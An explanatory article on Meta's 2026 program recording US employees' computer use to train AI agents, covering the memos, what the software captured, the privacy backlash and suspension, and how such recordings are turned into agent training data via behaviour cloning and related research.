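# Meta's Model Capability Initiative: recording employees' computer use to train AI agents

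## The announcement and what Meta wanted the recordings for

The Model Capability Initiative (MCI) is a Meta program that records how the company's US employees use their work computers and trains AI agents on the recordings. Meta announced it in April 2026. In early June, after staff protests, the company began letting employees pause the recording for half an hour at a time, as Hale reported in *'We have heard your concerns'* (2026). Meta suspended the program on June 22 after the discovery that the collected data was accessible to the whole company. Washenko reported the suspension that day in *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program* (2026). According to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026), MCI was still suspended in mid-September, and Meta had indicated that participation would be optional if the program resumed. By early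 December, there was no public sign that Meta had restarted or cancelled it.

### Computer-use agents and the dropdown problem

An AI agent carries out tasks, whereas a chatbot answers questions and leaves the user to act on the answers. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, gives the example of an email: a chatbot helps with the wording, while an agent could in theory read a coworker's message, work out a reply and send it. A computer-use agent works through the same screen, mouse and keyboard as a person. It takes in an image of the screen and produces an action, such as a click at a certain point or a key press. The screen changes in response, and the cycle repeats until the task is complete. Because the agent needs no special connection to each program, it can in principle use anything that a person can operate by hand, from an expenses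 form to an old internal database.

Meta justified MCI on the grounds that AI models were strong at research and coding but "still lack some of the basic ways that humans use computers", according to the internal announcement quoted by Business Standard. Its examples were choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts. This seems odd, since most people find using a menu much easier than programming.

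Part of the explanation is that code is text, which is what a language model takes in and produces, and the public web holds an enormous amount of code, much of it alongside explanations and corrections. A dropdown menu gives a model much less information. While the menu is closed, the screen shows only the current choice. To change it, the agent has to click the menu, wait for the list to open, take in a new image, find the right row, click a target a few millimeters tall, and check that the choice took effect. It may also have to scroll within the list without scrolling the page behind it. A click slightly off the edge closes the list, and the agent has to start again. Some menus also open when the pointer passes over them, while others require the user to type the first few letters.

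Written instructions skip nearly all of this. A help page tells the reader to choose Canada from the country menu without explaining how, because human readers already know. Even a model trained on a great many help pages may therefore have had very few descriptions of the movements involved to learn from. According to The Next Web's *Meta is installing tracking software on employees' computers*, Meta's rationale is that models struggle to pick up such small behaviors from general web data alone.

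Keyboard shortcuts are even harder to learn by watching a screen. If someone uses two shortcuts to copy a cell from one spreadsheet to another, a video of the screen shows the result but not which keys they pressed. The effect of a shortcut also depends on where and when it is used. Control+W closes the current tab in most browsers, which is useful at the end of a task but can lose the user's work halfway through a form. A log of real keystrokes, combined with images of the screen, shows which keys people press in which situations, information that help pages and screen videos lack.

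It is hard to judge from outside Meta how serious the weakness was in April 2026. The published passages of the announcement give no error rates, and they leave it unclear whose models had the problem. Reuters paraphrased the announcement as a comment on Meta's own models, while the wording in Business Standard refers to AI models in general. Also, an agent that writes code well can often avoid a menu by running a short script or using the connection that a program offers to other software. The weakness matters most where no such route exists, as with many websites and internal company tools.

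### The two memos of April 2026

Reuters saw two internal memos, sent a day apart, and most later coverage is based on its story. Khaleej Times ran the story as *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026).

Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, shared the earlier memo on Monday, April 20. He told employees that Meta would step up internal data collection as part of its "AI for Work" effort, now renamed the Agent Transformation Accelerator (ATA). Its goal was a company in which agents "primarily do the work" and employees "direct, review and help them improve". Bosworth wanted the agents to "automatically see where we felt the need to intervene", so they would do better next time.

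Under that plan, employees would keep producing training data after the agents had taken over most of the tasks. Recordings could show how an employee fills in a purchase order by hand, for example, and also where an agent went wrong when an employee stopped it halfway through one to fix a mistake. Bosworth did not explain in detail how Meta would train the agents, but he promised to be "rigorous" about building up data and "evals" (tests of a model's performance) for every kind of interaction in the company's work.

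The ATA was one of several changes Meta was making to have AI agents do more of its work. In March it set up an Applied AI engineering team to improve its models' coding ability and use them to make agents that could do the bulk of building, testing and shipping its products. By April it was moving software engineers it rated as "strong" into that team. It was also merging some job functions under a new title, "AI builder", and urging staff to use agents for coding and other tasks even where this slowed them down in the short term.

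A staff AI research scientist announced MCI in a memo on Tuesday, April 21, posted in a channel for Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division that builds the company's AI models. The software would run on work-related apps and websites and capture mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional snapshots of the screen. The scientist cited the menus and shortcuts as the reason for the recordings, and told colleagues that they could help the models improve "simply by doing their daily work".

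With MCI, Meta would collect examples from work that employees were already doing, rather than paying people to perform set tasks for the recorder. Meta installed the software on the computers of most of its US employees, according to The Next Web's *Meta CTO says employee-tracking data landed 'where it wasn't supposed to go'*.

Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, connected the two memos when he acknowledged to Reuters that the MCI data would be among the inputs for training the agents Bosworth had described. The Next Web reported that the MCI memo itself placed the program under the ATA, but the Reuters story attributes the ATA to Bosworth's memo alone. Employees learned within two days that Meta wanted agents to do most of the work and that it would record employees' computer use, with large layoffs due to begin in May.

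### What Meta said the data was for

Meta described the purpose in gentler terms to the press. Stone told Reuters that if the company was building agents to help people with everyday computer tasks, "our models need real examples of how people actually use them". The company gave almost the same sentence to Fortune (Roytburg, 2026, *Meta will start tracking employees' screens and keystrokes to train AI tools*) and to the newsletter Platformer (*The week that Meta employees became training data*).

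"People" in that sentence sounds like Meta's customers, but Bosworth's memo was about Meta's own workforce. The two purposes are compatible, since a dropdown menu works the same way in a payroll system as on an airline's website, and an agent that has learned to use one can probably use the other. But the purpose in the memo bore on employees' own jobs, which makes it a different thing to ask them to contribute to, and Meta's public statement left it out. Bosworth later emphasized consumers. In *Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth* (2026), a podcast interview with Alex Kantrowitz published on July 8, he said that OpenAI and Anthropic were concentrating on uses at work and that this was "not our major focus". He was describing Meta's products, though, rather than the internal operations his April memo covered.

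Stone said that Meta would use the data only for model training, and he specifically ruled out performance assessments. He also said that safeguards were in place to protect "sensitive content", but did not explain which kinds of data the software would leave out.

Meta's promise not to use the recordings in performance reviews did not rule out training an agent to do an employee's job, because that is model training too. Stone's reported remarks also did not cover who inside Meta would be able to open the data, the issue that later halted the program. The Next Web noted in April that the assurance about performance reviews had met with scepticism but that no evidence had emerged of Meta breaking it. The software was only just being installed on employees' computers at the time, so there had been little opportunity for any to emerge.

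### The shortage of agent data

Meta had been spending heavily on the other things that go into an AI model, with planned capital expenditure of up to $135 billion for 2026, according to Roytburg. Records of people using software are harder to obtain. AI companies could collect web pages in bulk because people had already published them to communicate with one another, but nobody publishes a log of their mouse movements.

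Alexandr Wang had made this argument in 2024, two years before MCI, in an interview with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that Platformer quotes. He was then chief executive of Scale AI, a company he had co-founded, and had a commercial interest in the argument because Scale produces training data for AI developers. Wang said that for many of the abilities developers wanted to build into models, "the biggest blocker is actually a lack of data". He also said that "there's no pool of really valuable agent data that's just sitting around anywhere" and that developers would therefore have to work out how to produce it.

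In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% stake in Scale and hired Wang. At the end of that month Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced in a memo that the company would combine its AI work into Meta Superintelligence Labs, led by Wang. The group included the existing model and product teams and the fundamental research group, as Shibu reported in *Mark Zuckerberg Reveals Meta Superintelligence Labs* (2025). Ten months later the MCI memo appeared in a channel belonging to this division, whose head had built his career on supplying training data. Platformer infers that MCI is one attempt to solve the problem Wang had described, and the purpose given in the memo closely fits that reading.

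Other developers also wanted workplace data. Roytburg cites reports from January 2026 that OpenAI, through the training-data firm Handshake AI, was asking contractors to upload real presentations, spreadsheets and other work from their previous jobs, with confidential material removed. Those files show the finished work but little of how people produced it, such as which menus they opened or what they tried and undid. MCI was an attempt to capture that process.

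In a July interview, Bosworth said that Meta had all the computing power and data it needed. He was speaking of general-purpose models, and a company can have plenty of text and still lack recordings of people at work. When Kantrowitz named computing power and good researchers as the ingredients of a leading model, Bosworth added "great data" and said that Meta had it. He blamed the disappointing reception of Llama 4, Meta's 2025 model, on research, saying that the team had used up its new ideas on the previous version and so fell behind on techniques such as reasoning. According to the summary published with the transcript of *Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth*, he also defended the use of employee data as "genius" because it captures the long tail of human behavior, meaning the many uncommon things that people do with a computer and that a list of set tasks would miss.

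### Which models the recordings were for

No available source names a specific model that the recordings were meant to train. The April memos refer to the company's models and agents in general, and Ars Technica's *Meta will train AI agents by tracking employees' mouse, keyboard use* (2026) refers only to "future AI agents". When Bosworth spoke to Kantrowitz, Meta's latest released model was Muse Spark, and he made clear that it was not the company's most advanced.

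Two later releases seem like natural uses for the data, though the evidence is only circumstantial. On September 8 Meta launched Muse, a personal agent for adults in the United States. Ortutay quotes the company's description, which says Muse can open a browser and fill out forms, a task that often involves dropdown menus. In October Meta released a set of models for personal and professional agents, which Riley (2026) covers in *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models*. MCI had collected data for about two months when Meta suspended it, and the company has not explained what it did with the recordings or whether it trained any model on them, as Business Standard reported in September.

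## What the software recorded

Meta's April announcement described MCI in a few lines, and most details about its reach emerged over the next two months. Meta disclosed some details in the announcement and in a question-and-answer document for staff. Employees found the rest by examining the software's log files, but Meta disputes their conclusions.

### Devices, workers and apps

MCI ran on company computers in the United States but not on employees' phones. According to Entrepreneur's *‘This Makes Me Super Uncomfortable’*, the rollout covered temporary and contract staff as well as full-time employees. A pop-up on each work laptop asked the user to enable the tool, but Bosworth told staff that they could not opt out on those laptops.

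Not every US employee's computer was recording. Some people put off the installation despite repeated notifications, according to WIRED's *An Engineer’s Post Protesting Laptop Surveillance Is Going Viral Inside Meta* (2026). Others found device settings that disabled the program, according to heise's *After protests*. In the staff petition, *Petition Against Meta's Model Capability Initiative*, employees also complained of a "selective opt-out afforded to executives". Meta has not published the number of computers involved.

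The software worked from a list of approved apps and websites. The Reuters reporters Paul and Sterling found in May that the list Meta had shared with staff had more than 200 entries, and Dave Arnold, a Meta spokesperson, confirmed the approximate number. The full list is not public, but news reports name ten entries. Entrepreneur lists Gmail, Google Chat, VS Code (a program for writing code) and Metamate, Meta's internal AI assistant. RTÉ's *Why every click you make at work* adds Google, LinkedIn, Wikipedia, Slack (a workplace messaging service) and GitHub (a site for storing and sharing code). The Next Web's *Meta’s employee mouse-click tracking tool is collecting EU data* (2026) lists Google Docs.

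Even these ten cover a large part of an office job: looking things up, writing, talking to colleagues and programming. A recording limited to certain apps can still capture private matters, because people use the same apps for those and for work. When employees raised the risk to their health and financial information, Bosworth replied that "Gmail is an approved context" and that they might do best not to check personal email on a work computer, Platformer reported. His advice suggests that employees could not rely on the software to distinguish a personal inbox from a work one. LinkedIn raises a similar problem, because many people use it to look for another job.

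### Inputs and screen images

Within the approved apps, the software recorded mouse movements, the location of clicks, and keystrokes, including shortcuts. It also took images of the screen.

A complete keystroke log includes text that was deleted before sending, such as an angry sentence that someone replaced with a polite one. According to heise, Meta told staff in early June that the system would summarize their activity instead of recording the exact words they typed. Meta presented this as an additional privacy measure, which implies that the software had been storing exact words until then.

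Meta was less precise about the screen images. The April memo described "occasional snapshots" of screen content, taken "for context", according to Allwork.Space's *Meta To Track Employee Keystrokes, Mouse Movements To Train AI Models* (2026). It is unclear from the published accounts of the memo how often the software took images, or whether a timer, a click or a change of window triggered them. Someone who clicks 2,000 times in an eight-hour day would produce 2,000 images if every click triggered one, but only 48 if the software took one every ten minutes. WIRED described the tool as recording employees' screens in certain apps, without the word "occasional".

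Screen images can also capture what other people have written, whereas keystrokes and clicks record only the user's own actions. According to Paul and Sterling, Meta acknowledged in its question-and-answer document that the tool would capture the contents of emails and direct messages sent to US staff, including those from colleagues abroad. Of the data types Meta had announced, only the screen images could contain the text of an incoming message.

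This was a significant concession, because Meta had introduced MCI as a way to learn about menus and shortcuts. Arnold responded that the tool focused on how people interact with computers, not on the content of their screens. Meta similarly told the Irish data protection regulator that recording screen content was not part of the tool's "primary purpose". Both statements describe what Meta wanted from the images. They can be true while the software stores a great deal of content, because an image of a dropdown menu also includes the email next to it.

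### The employee's analysis of the log files

The broadest account of the recording came from a Meta employee. She analyzed MCI's log files in detail with help from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and shared the analysis in an internal post. Other employees repeated the analysis, according to Paul and Sterling.

She concluded that Meta had attached MCI to its existing data security software, which gave the program access to much more than mouse and keyboard input. Her list included:

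- changes that employees made to code
- the times when a computer went to sleep and woke up
- the addresses of the web pages that employees visited
- anything they copied and pasted, through the clipboard

Companies often use security software to catch employees sending confidential material outside, and such software has reason to monitor web addresses and the clipboard. According to the analysis, MCI then stored this information less securely, without encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Anyone who can open an unencrypted file can read its contents, including a password that an employee has just pasted into a login page. It is unclear from the Reuters account whether the unencrypted copies were on the laptops, on Meta's servers or both.

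If the analysis is right, the list of approved apps also limited the recording less than it appeared to. Sleep and wake times apply to the whole computer rather than to a single app, and clipboard text can come from a program not on the list, such as a password manager.

The employee argued that Meta could use records this detailed to build "a complete behavioral model" of a person doing office work. In her view, the resulting AI would be able to operate a dropdown menu and also decide which menu to use, what to choose from it and what to do afterwards.

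Arnold called the post's conclusions "fundamentally inaccurate" but declined to address questions about its specific claims, so it is unclear what he was denying. He may have meant that MCI did not collect clipboard text or web addresses, or that it did but Meta was not building the kind of model the employee described. Two other employees told Reuters that the post had later disappeared, and Arnold would not say whether Meta had removed it. He also declined to answer detailed questions about how much data the tool was collecting and whether it was legal.

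The repeat analyses make it less likely that Claude misread one set of files. They are weaker evidence about what Meta did with the data, since a program can log information on a laptop without sending all of it to a training set. Outsiders cannot check either side's account because neither the log files nor a technical description of the software is public. The claim that MCI recorded more than Meta had announced seems credible, but exactly what it recorded remains in dispute.

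### Internet quotas and battery life

Some employees complained in internal posts that the software had made their home internet usage spike, in some cases using up a month's quota within days, Paul and Sterling reported. Others complained about battery life. In a June 2 memo, Stephane Kasriel, a vice president in Meta Superintelligence Labs, told staff that the team had made "several optimizations" to reduce battery drain, according to Allwork.Space's *Meta Scales Back Employee Tracking Plan After Internal Backlash* (2026). Meta also let employees apply for exemptions if they feared bandwidth problems at home or had limited access to power while working in the field, heise reported.

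TechSpot infers from these complaints that the software may have been logging and uploading data continuously rather than sampling at wider intervals.

A rough calculation with assumed file sizes supports part of this. If the software recorded the pointer's position 100 times a second for eight hours, using 50 bytes each time, it would produce 144 megabytes a day. Keystrokes would add only a few more. One screen image per minute, at one megabyte each, would add 480 megabytes. The total over a month of working days would be about 14 gigabytes, which most home connections could handle easily. But one image per second would produce almost 29 gigabytes a day and use up a 100-gigabyte quota in four days.

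So mouse and keyboard data alone probably cannot explain the complaints, and truly occasional snapshots probably cannot either. But Reuters did not report the size of the quotas. If they were closer to a terabyte, an image every second would take more than a month to use one up, and a fault such as uploading the same files repeatedly would be a more likely explanation. Other household internet use would also count toward the quota. The complaints show that some laptops were sending a lot of data, but not what the data contained.

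### Where the data went

In April, Meta told staff and the press little about where it would store the recordings. A company representative said managers would not have access to them, according to Fox News. In the June memo, Meta added that only a few engineers could access the raw data, heise reported.

On June 22, Meta sent out an internal security notice about the exposure that led it to suspend the program. According to WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program*, the notice referred to employee data in 45,000 Hive tables. Hive is a system for storing very large amounts of data in tables that people can query. Documents seen by WIRED listed "full prompts and transcriptions, private conversations, people and performance data" among the contents. Prompts are the instructions people type into AI tools.

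This evidence comes from Meta's own response to an incident, so it is stronger than the log analysis in showing that Meta's central storage held the content of people's work as well as their clicks. It does not confirm the employee's claims about the clipboard or about sleep and wake times. The presence of performance data does not prove that Meta used MCI to evaluate anyone, because the software could have recorded this data while a manager was writing a review in an approved app.

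There is little evidence of where the data went after these tables. The Next Web said the wider program aimed to train Meta's Muse Spark family of models, but it cited no document for this.

### Why the records reveal more together

Most of these data types reveal fairly little on their own. Identifying what someone clicked requires an image of the screen as well as the click's coordinates. A web address identifies a page but not what the visitor did there. Timestamps link the records, which together can be much more informative than any one of them.

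The following ten-minute example is invented. It assumes that the employee's list of data types was correct and that every app involved was on the approved list.

| Time | Record | Data type |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The laptop wakes after 50 minutes | Sleep and wake times |
| 10:01 | An email from a hospital is open in Gmail | Screen image |
| 10:02 | "Thursday 2 p.m., Radiology, third floor" | Clipboard |
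| 10:03 | The address of a calendar page | Web address |
| 10:03 | A click at 812 across, 440 down, then Control+V | Click and keystrokes |
| 10:05 | "I have a scan on Thursday", deleted, then "I'm out Thursday afternoon" | Keystrokes in a chat with a manager |
| 10:09 | Three changed lines in a payments program | Code change |

The calendar address alone shows only that someone opened a calendar. The click and the paste command show that they put something into it, and the clipboard shows what they pasted. Together with the email and the chat, these records show that the employee has a hospital scan on Thursday and decided not to tell her manager why she would be away. The code change could help identify her even if Meta had removed her name, since colleagues can often look up who edited a file.

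The same links make the record useful for training an agent, because they show how a person finds an appointment in an email, moves it to a calendar and tells a colleague about the absence. Without the clipboard data, the record would show text appearing in the calendar but not where it came from. Without the sleep and wake times, a 50-minute break could look like a very long pause in the middle of a task. Deleting one or two data types is therefore unlikely to solve the privacy problem easily, since the details that expose the employee often also explain her actions.

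### Comparison with ordinary monitoring software

Employers were monitoring office computers long before MCI. RTÉ cites a 2023 Resume Builder survey in which 96% of US companies with remote staff used monitoring software. Products such as Hubstaff and Teramind track active hours, idle time, keystrokes per minute and app use, and take screenshots at random intervals. Meta had also monitored activity on its own machines in some form for years, according to a source cited by Entrepreneur.

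The two kinds of software therefore overlap in what they collect. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Yale University quoted by Reuters, said that companies had historically used computer logging and screenshots to look for misconduct or activity unrelated to work. In her view, Meta's keystroke logging went further and put office workers under a degree of real-time surveillance that only delivery drivers and gig workers had experienced before. TechRadar also considered MCI more detailed and more specific in purpose than earlier workplace monitoring.

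A manager checking whether someone is working needs only the person's name and summary figures, such as 40 keystrokes a minute and six active hours. Those figures are almost useless for training an agent, which depends on a record of which keys the person pressed, in what order, and what was on the screen at the time. That record doesn't need a name attached, so Meta could promise to separate the recordings from employees' identities and still collect far more about their work than a productivity score requires.

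WIRED reported that US employers generally have broad freedom to monitor devices for purposes such as security and evaluation, but that using such monitoring to collect training data for computer-use agents appeared to be new. Other developers had typically recorded volunteers, sometimes paying them. Volunteers can close a personal inbox before recording starts, but Meta recorded its employees during their ordinary work, and at first they could not pause the software.

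## How recordings of computer work are used to train an agent

Meta has not published how it trained, or planned to train, agents on the MCI recordings. Several research groups have explained how they train agents on their own recordings, and some have released their software and data. Meta may have used different methods, but it would also have had to turn a recorder's stream of pointer positions, key presses and images into much tidier data for a model to learn from.

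### Trajectories and behavior cloning

The usual unit of training data is a trajectory, the ordered record of one attempt at a task. It starts with an instruction I, such as "Set the shipping country to Canada", and then alternates between the state of the screen, s, and the action the person took, a: (I, s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, sₙ, aₙ). The last action marks the task as finished.

The simplest way to learn from trajectories is behavior cloning. The model receives everything up to a certain moment, and training adjusts it so that the action the person took next becomes more probable. Training tries to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

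Loss = Σₜ −log π(aₜ | I, s₀, …, sₜ, a₀, …, aₜ₋₁)

- Σₜ adds up the terms for every step t in the trajectory.
- π is the model, which assigns a probability to each possible action.
- aₜ is the action the person took at step t.
- The vertical bar means "given". To its right is what the model receives: the instruction I, the screens from s₀ up to the current one, sₜ, and the earlier actions a₀ to aₜ₋₁.
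- −log turns a probability into a penalty. With natural logarithms, a probability of 1 costs nothing, 0.5 costs about 0.7 and 0.01 costs about 4.6.

The formula gives the model a lower loss for matching the person's action, even when the action was a mistake or the task failed. It also treats the recorded action as the only right answer, although someone could open the same menu with a click or with the keyboard. Accepting only one answer is a problem in testing too. *OPENCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test built from 100 recorded tasks, with several acceptable actions listed by hand for each step. A click counted as correct if it landed anywhere inside a box around the target.

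### From raw events to training steps

OpenCUA, the subject of that paper, is an open framework that covers every stage of building a computer-use agent, from the recording software to the trained model. The recorder runs in the background on a person's own computer and captures screen video, mouse and keyboard signals, and the accessibility tree, which is a structured list of the buttons, menus and text on the screen. The people making the recordings chose tasks using a list of about 200 applications and websites. They then reviewed each recording, wrote an instruction describing the overall goal, and submitted both.

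A typical task produces thousands of low-level events, far too many to train on efficiently. OpenCUA applies a set of rules to reduce them:

- A pointer movement that ends in a click becomes part of the click, and only its start and end positions survive.
- Successive turns of the scroll wheel become one scroll.
- A run of letters becomes one string of text.
- Control and C pressed together become one shortcut.

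The output is a short list of commands, such as click(x, y) or write(text), that a program can carry out on a real computer.

Each action then needs an image of the screen as it was beforehand. For a click, OpenCUA goes back to the start of the pointer's movement and searches backward from there for the last frame that looks different. In the frame at the moment of the click, the pointer is already on the button, so a model trained on such frames could learn to click wherever the pointer happens to be, which only works if the pointer is already in the right place.

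This step makes it important how often MCI captures the screen. Meta called the images "occasional snapshots", whereas OpenCUA could pick its frames from continuous video. If a recorder took one image every ten minutes, most clicks would have no matching image and would be of little use for behavior cloning.

A recorder can save selected screenshots instead of continuous video. *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues, 2026) describes a recorder that groups input into short bursts and keeps the screenshots from just before and after each burst. In the paper's test, this cut storage from 295 to 76 megabytes without significantly affecting the quality of the resulting action descriptions.

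### Choosing Canada from a dropdown menu

A dropdown menu, one of Meta's examples, can illustrate the reduction. Suppose someone filling in a shipping form has to change the country from the United States to Canada. She moves the pointer to the menu and clicks, types "can" to jump down the list, and presses Enter.

Suppose the recorder notes the pointer's position 100 times a second and the movement takes 0.6 seconds. That gives 60 positions. The click adds two events, one for pressing the button and one for releasing it, and the four keys add eight more. The 70 raw events become three training steps:

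| Step | Screen before the action | Raw events | Action to predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Closed menu showing "United States", pointer elsewhere | 60 pointer positions, button down, button up | click(742, 418) |
| 2 | Open list with "United States" highlighted | 6 key events | write("can") |
| 3 | Open list with "Canada" highlighted | 2 key events | press("enter") |

Suppose a model, before training on this example, gives these three actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.8. Typing has a low probability because the model gives a higher one to scrolling through the list. The penalties are 0.69, 2.30 and 0.22, a total of 3.22, and step 2 accounts for about 70% of it. Training will therefore act most strongly on that step. If the probability of typing "can" rises to 0.6 and the others stay the same, the total falls to 1.43.

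One recording would barely change a large model. But if the recordings show thousands of people typing the first letters of an entry to select it in thousands of different menus, the model can learn that this usually works in an open list, and it can learn from the exceptions when it doesn't.

### Adding the reasons

When Wang and colleagues trained models on only the screens and actions from about 27,000 trajectories, the success rate was just 4.4% on OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks in real desktop software. A likely reason is that a recording shows what a person did but not why. For example, the person who clicked on the country menu could have been starting a correction or checking which countries the shop delivers to.

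The team therefore had an AI model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, write an explanation for each step afterward. The model first compares the images from before and after the action to decide whether the step was correct and necessary. It then describes the screen, writes out a line of thought, and briefly states the action. For step 2 of the shipping form, the thought might be that the list is open, Canada is out of view, and typing its first letters will select it. The model also rewrites vague task instructions to fit what the person did.

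The agent then learns to produce the explanation and the action together. If rₜ is the explanation, each term of the loss becomes −log π(rₜ, aₜ | …), conditioned on the same inputs as before. In practice the agent receives only some of the earlier screens. OpenCUA by default supplies three screenshots and gives older steps as brief text, because more images slow training and add little.

Wang and colleagues' dataset has 22,625 tasks, averaging 18.6 steps each, and took six months to record. It covers more than 140 applications and 190 websites on Windows, macOS and Ubuntu. Clicks make up around 60% of the actions. Keyboard shortcuts, the other skill that Meta wanted to improve, make up only about 2%.

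The largest OpenCUA model completed 45.0% of tasks on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the benchmark. The written reasoning can't be credited with the whole rise from 4.4%, because this model was also much bigger and trained on more data, including about 8,000 trajectories produced by other AI models. A fairer comparison is with a smaller model trained on 27,000 trajectories with the reasoning, which completed 18.5% of tasks, about four times the original 4.4%.

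### What ordinary office recordings lack

The people who recorded tasks for OpenCUA said what they were trying to do, and reviewers checked the results. MCI recorded employees during their normal work, so its recordings have no instructions, no marks showing where one task ends and another begins, and no labels for success.

The missing boundaries between tasks may be the most awkward of these problems. An employee might start an expense report, answer a message about lunch, search her email for a receipt and go back to the report. Both interruptions appear in the recording, but only the email search is part of the task. A model trained on the unsorted recording could learn to treat the lunch message as part of filing expenses.

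*Inducing Task Models from Computer-Use Traces* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to sort such streams automatically. An AI model compares the screens before and after each event and describes what the event did. It groups events into activities, such as requesting a change to a web page, and assigns each activity to an existing task or a new one. File names, web addresses and other recurring details help it recognize the same task in different programs. As it works, the model also writes a statement of each task's goal, which could serve as the missing instruction.

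To test the sorting, the researchers took recordings that each showed a person doing one assigned task, cut 2 to 15 of these recordings into pieces, and shuffled the pieces together. The method's grouping scored 0.974 for agreement with the true grouping, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give. Its count of the tasks was off by about half a task on average.

I would expect real office work to be harder.

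Each original recording covered a single assigned task, so the shuffled pieces probably differed from each other more than two related tasks done by the same employee would.

A success label is harder to reconstruct. Benchmarks use purpose-built checks. OSWorld, as *Work Agents* (2026) describes, runs a script for each task that inspects the resulting files and application states. Nobody writes such scripts for ordinary work. An AI model can estimate success from the last few screens, since a confirmation page suggests that an expense report was submitted. But the finance department may reject the report two days later, and the rejection might appear only on someone else's computer. Behavior cloning can run without success labels, but it then imitates failed attempts as readily as successful ones.

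Unsorted recordings can also be used without tasks or labels. Shaikh and colleagues trained a model to predict what a person will do next, using what the person actually did as the correct answer. Their main dataset covered a month of phone use by 20 people. About 17% of the model's predicted sequences matched the person's later actions well. Predicting a user's actions is different from carrying out instructions, but an assistant could benefit from both abilities.

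### Inferring actions from video

Software tutorials on YouTube usually have the task in the title, and the narrator often explains each step, but there is no log of the clicks and keystrokes. An inverse dynamics model can estimate them by taking two successive screens and assigning a probability to each possible action between them, p(aₜ | sₜ, sₜ₊₁).

Inferring which action a person took is easier than choosing an agent's next action, because the recording also shows the screen that followed. If a list has just appeared under a menu, the person almost certainly clicked the menu. An agent has to choose its action before that screen exists.

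*Agentic World Modeling* (2026) describes Video PreTraining, a 2022 Minecraft project that made the approach well known. The researchers trained an inverse dynamics model on a small amount of play with logged actions, then used it to label the actions in a much larger set of internet videos. They then trained an agent to play the game by behavior cloning on the labeled videos.

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *VideoAgentTrek*, did something similar with software tutorials. They first removed stretches of video without a visible cursor, such as slides. One model then identified the type of each action and when it started and ended, and another extracted details such as the position of a click or the text typed. They had trained both models on OpenCUA-style recordings, which pair screen video with logged input. A language model added a short reason for each step, using the narration within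 a minute of the action. The pipeline turned 39,000 videos into 1.52 million steps. Training an agent on these steps before human demonstrations raised its success rate on OSWorld-Verified from 9.3% to 15.8%.

In *Watch and Learn*, Song, Song and colleagues (2025) first had a program, rather than people, browse live web pages and log more than 600,000 of its own actions, with the screens before and after each one. They trained an inverse dynamics model on this data to choose among six actions (click, release, scroll, type, wait and move) and fill in the position or text where needed. They then used the model to label 53,125 tutorial videos.

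In a test with 100 examples of each action, the model got both the action and its details right 91.7% of the time. It was more accurate on clicks (95%) than on typing (86%). The test examples came from the same automated browsing as the training data, so the error rate may be higher on videos of desktop programs.

Wrong labels can make an agent worse. Song and colleagues also labeled the same videos with an older method, which was right 72.3% of the time in their test. Training on the older method's labels lowered one agent's OSWorld-Verified score from 27.3% to 23.8%, while training on the new labels raised it from 27.3% to 31.1%.

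A log of real mouse and keyboard input makes this step unnecessary, because it already contains the action. The log helps most when the screen shows little about which action the user took. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that several actions may produce similar outcomes. The shipping form looks the same whether the user typed "can", pressed the down arrow or clicked on Canada. A log also records keyboard shortcuts, which have no separate category among the six actions in *Watch and Learn*.

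Shaikh and colleagues tested how much the input log helps by having an AI model describe the actions in three ten-minute recordings, with and without the log. Two of the researchers then judged which descriptions best matched a human-written account. Descriptions made with the log won 85.8% of their comparisons, compared with 49.6% for those made without it. The researchers attributed the difference to short keyboard actions, such as switching windows, that are easy to miss in images. The difference is large, but the test was small and the judges were also the tool's developers.

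Developers can also use logs and videos together. Lu and colleagues needed logged input to train the models that labeled their videos, and a company with a large store of employee recordings could use those recordings to train similar models. There is no evidence that Meta did so.

### Small errors in long tasks

Even an agent that takes the right action 98% of the time will fail most 50-step tasks if every step has to go right. Its chance of finishing a task of n steps is 0.98ⁿ, which is about 36% for 50 steps.

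Office tasks can easily be this long. In Salesforce, a program for managing customer records, setting up rules for a sales territory takes a person 31 steps across 8 pages (Dai, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, *SCUBA*, 2025). An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time would complete this task about 53% of the time. To finish 90% of 50-step tasks, it would need to get each step right 99.8% of the time.

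The calculation is approximate because it assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never corrects one. A wrong click can lead to a screen that the training data rarely included, which makes another wrong click more likely. Wang and colleagues found that their agents sometimes repeated an action that had no effect, often indefinitely. But if the agent noticed and reversed half of its errors, its effective reliability would be 99% per step, and its chance of completing 50 steps would rise to about 60%.

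An agent learns very little about correcting mistakes from flawless demonstrations, because they never show the screens that follow a mistake. Suppose the user of the shipping form types only "ca", presses Enter and gets Cambodia. She opens the menu again, types "can" and gets Canada. Her recording now includes a form with the wrong country and the steps that fix it.

For this reason, OpenCUA did not require error-free recordings. When its checking process finds a mistaken step, training skips that step so that the agent doesn't learn to repeat it. The steps that fix the mistake stay in, with written reasoning about what went wrong. In a test on a small model, using this fuller reasoning instead of a simpler kind raised the OSWorld score from 11.5% to 15.3%. Wang and colleagues suspect that better self-correction explains the gain, but they did not isolate it from the other benefits of more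 detailed reasoning.

One of their trained agents recovered from a mistake while installing a Chrome extension from a folder on the desktop. It reached the right page after three clicks through the browser's menus, but then followed a link to the Chrome Web Store and ended up at a sign-in screen. It went back, opened the menu again and returned to the right page. The detour wasted six steps, and the agent completed the task at step 15.

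In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) put agents into faulty states partway through tasks and found that they rarely recovered on their own. When the agents were told to restore a particular earlier state, their success rate rose more than tenfold. This suggests that they had much of the necessary skill but didn't use it unprompted. Recordings of people noticing and undoing their own mistakes might help agents learn to do so.

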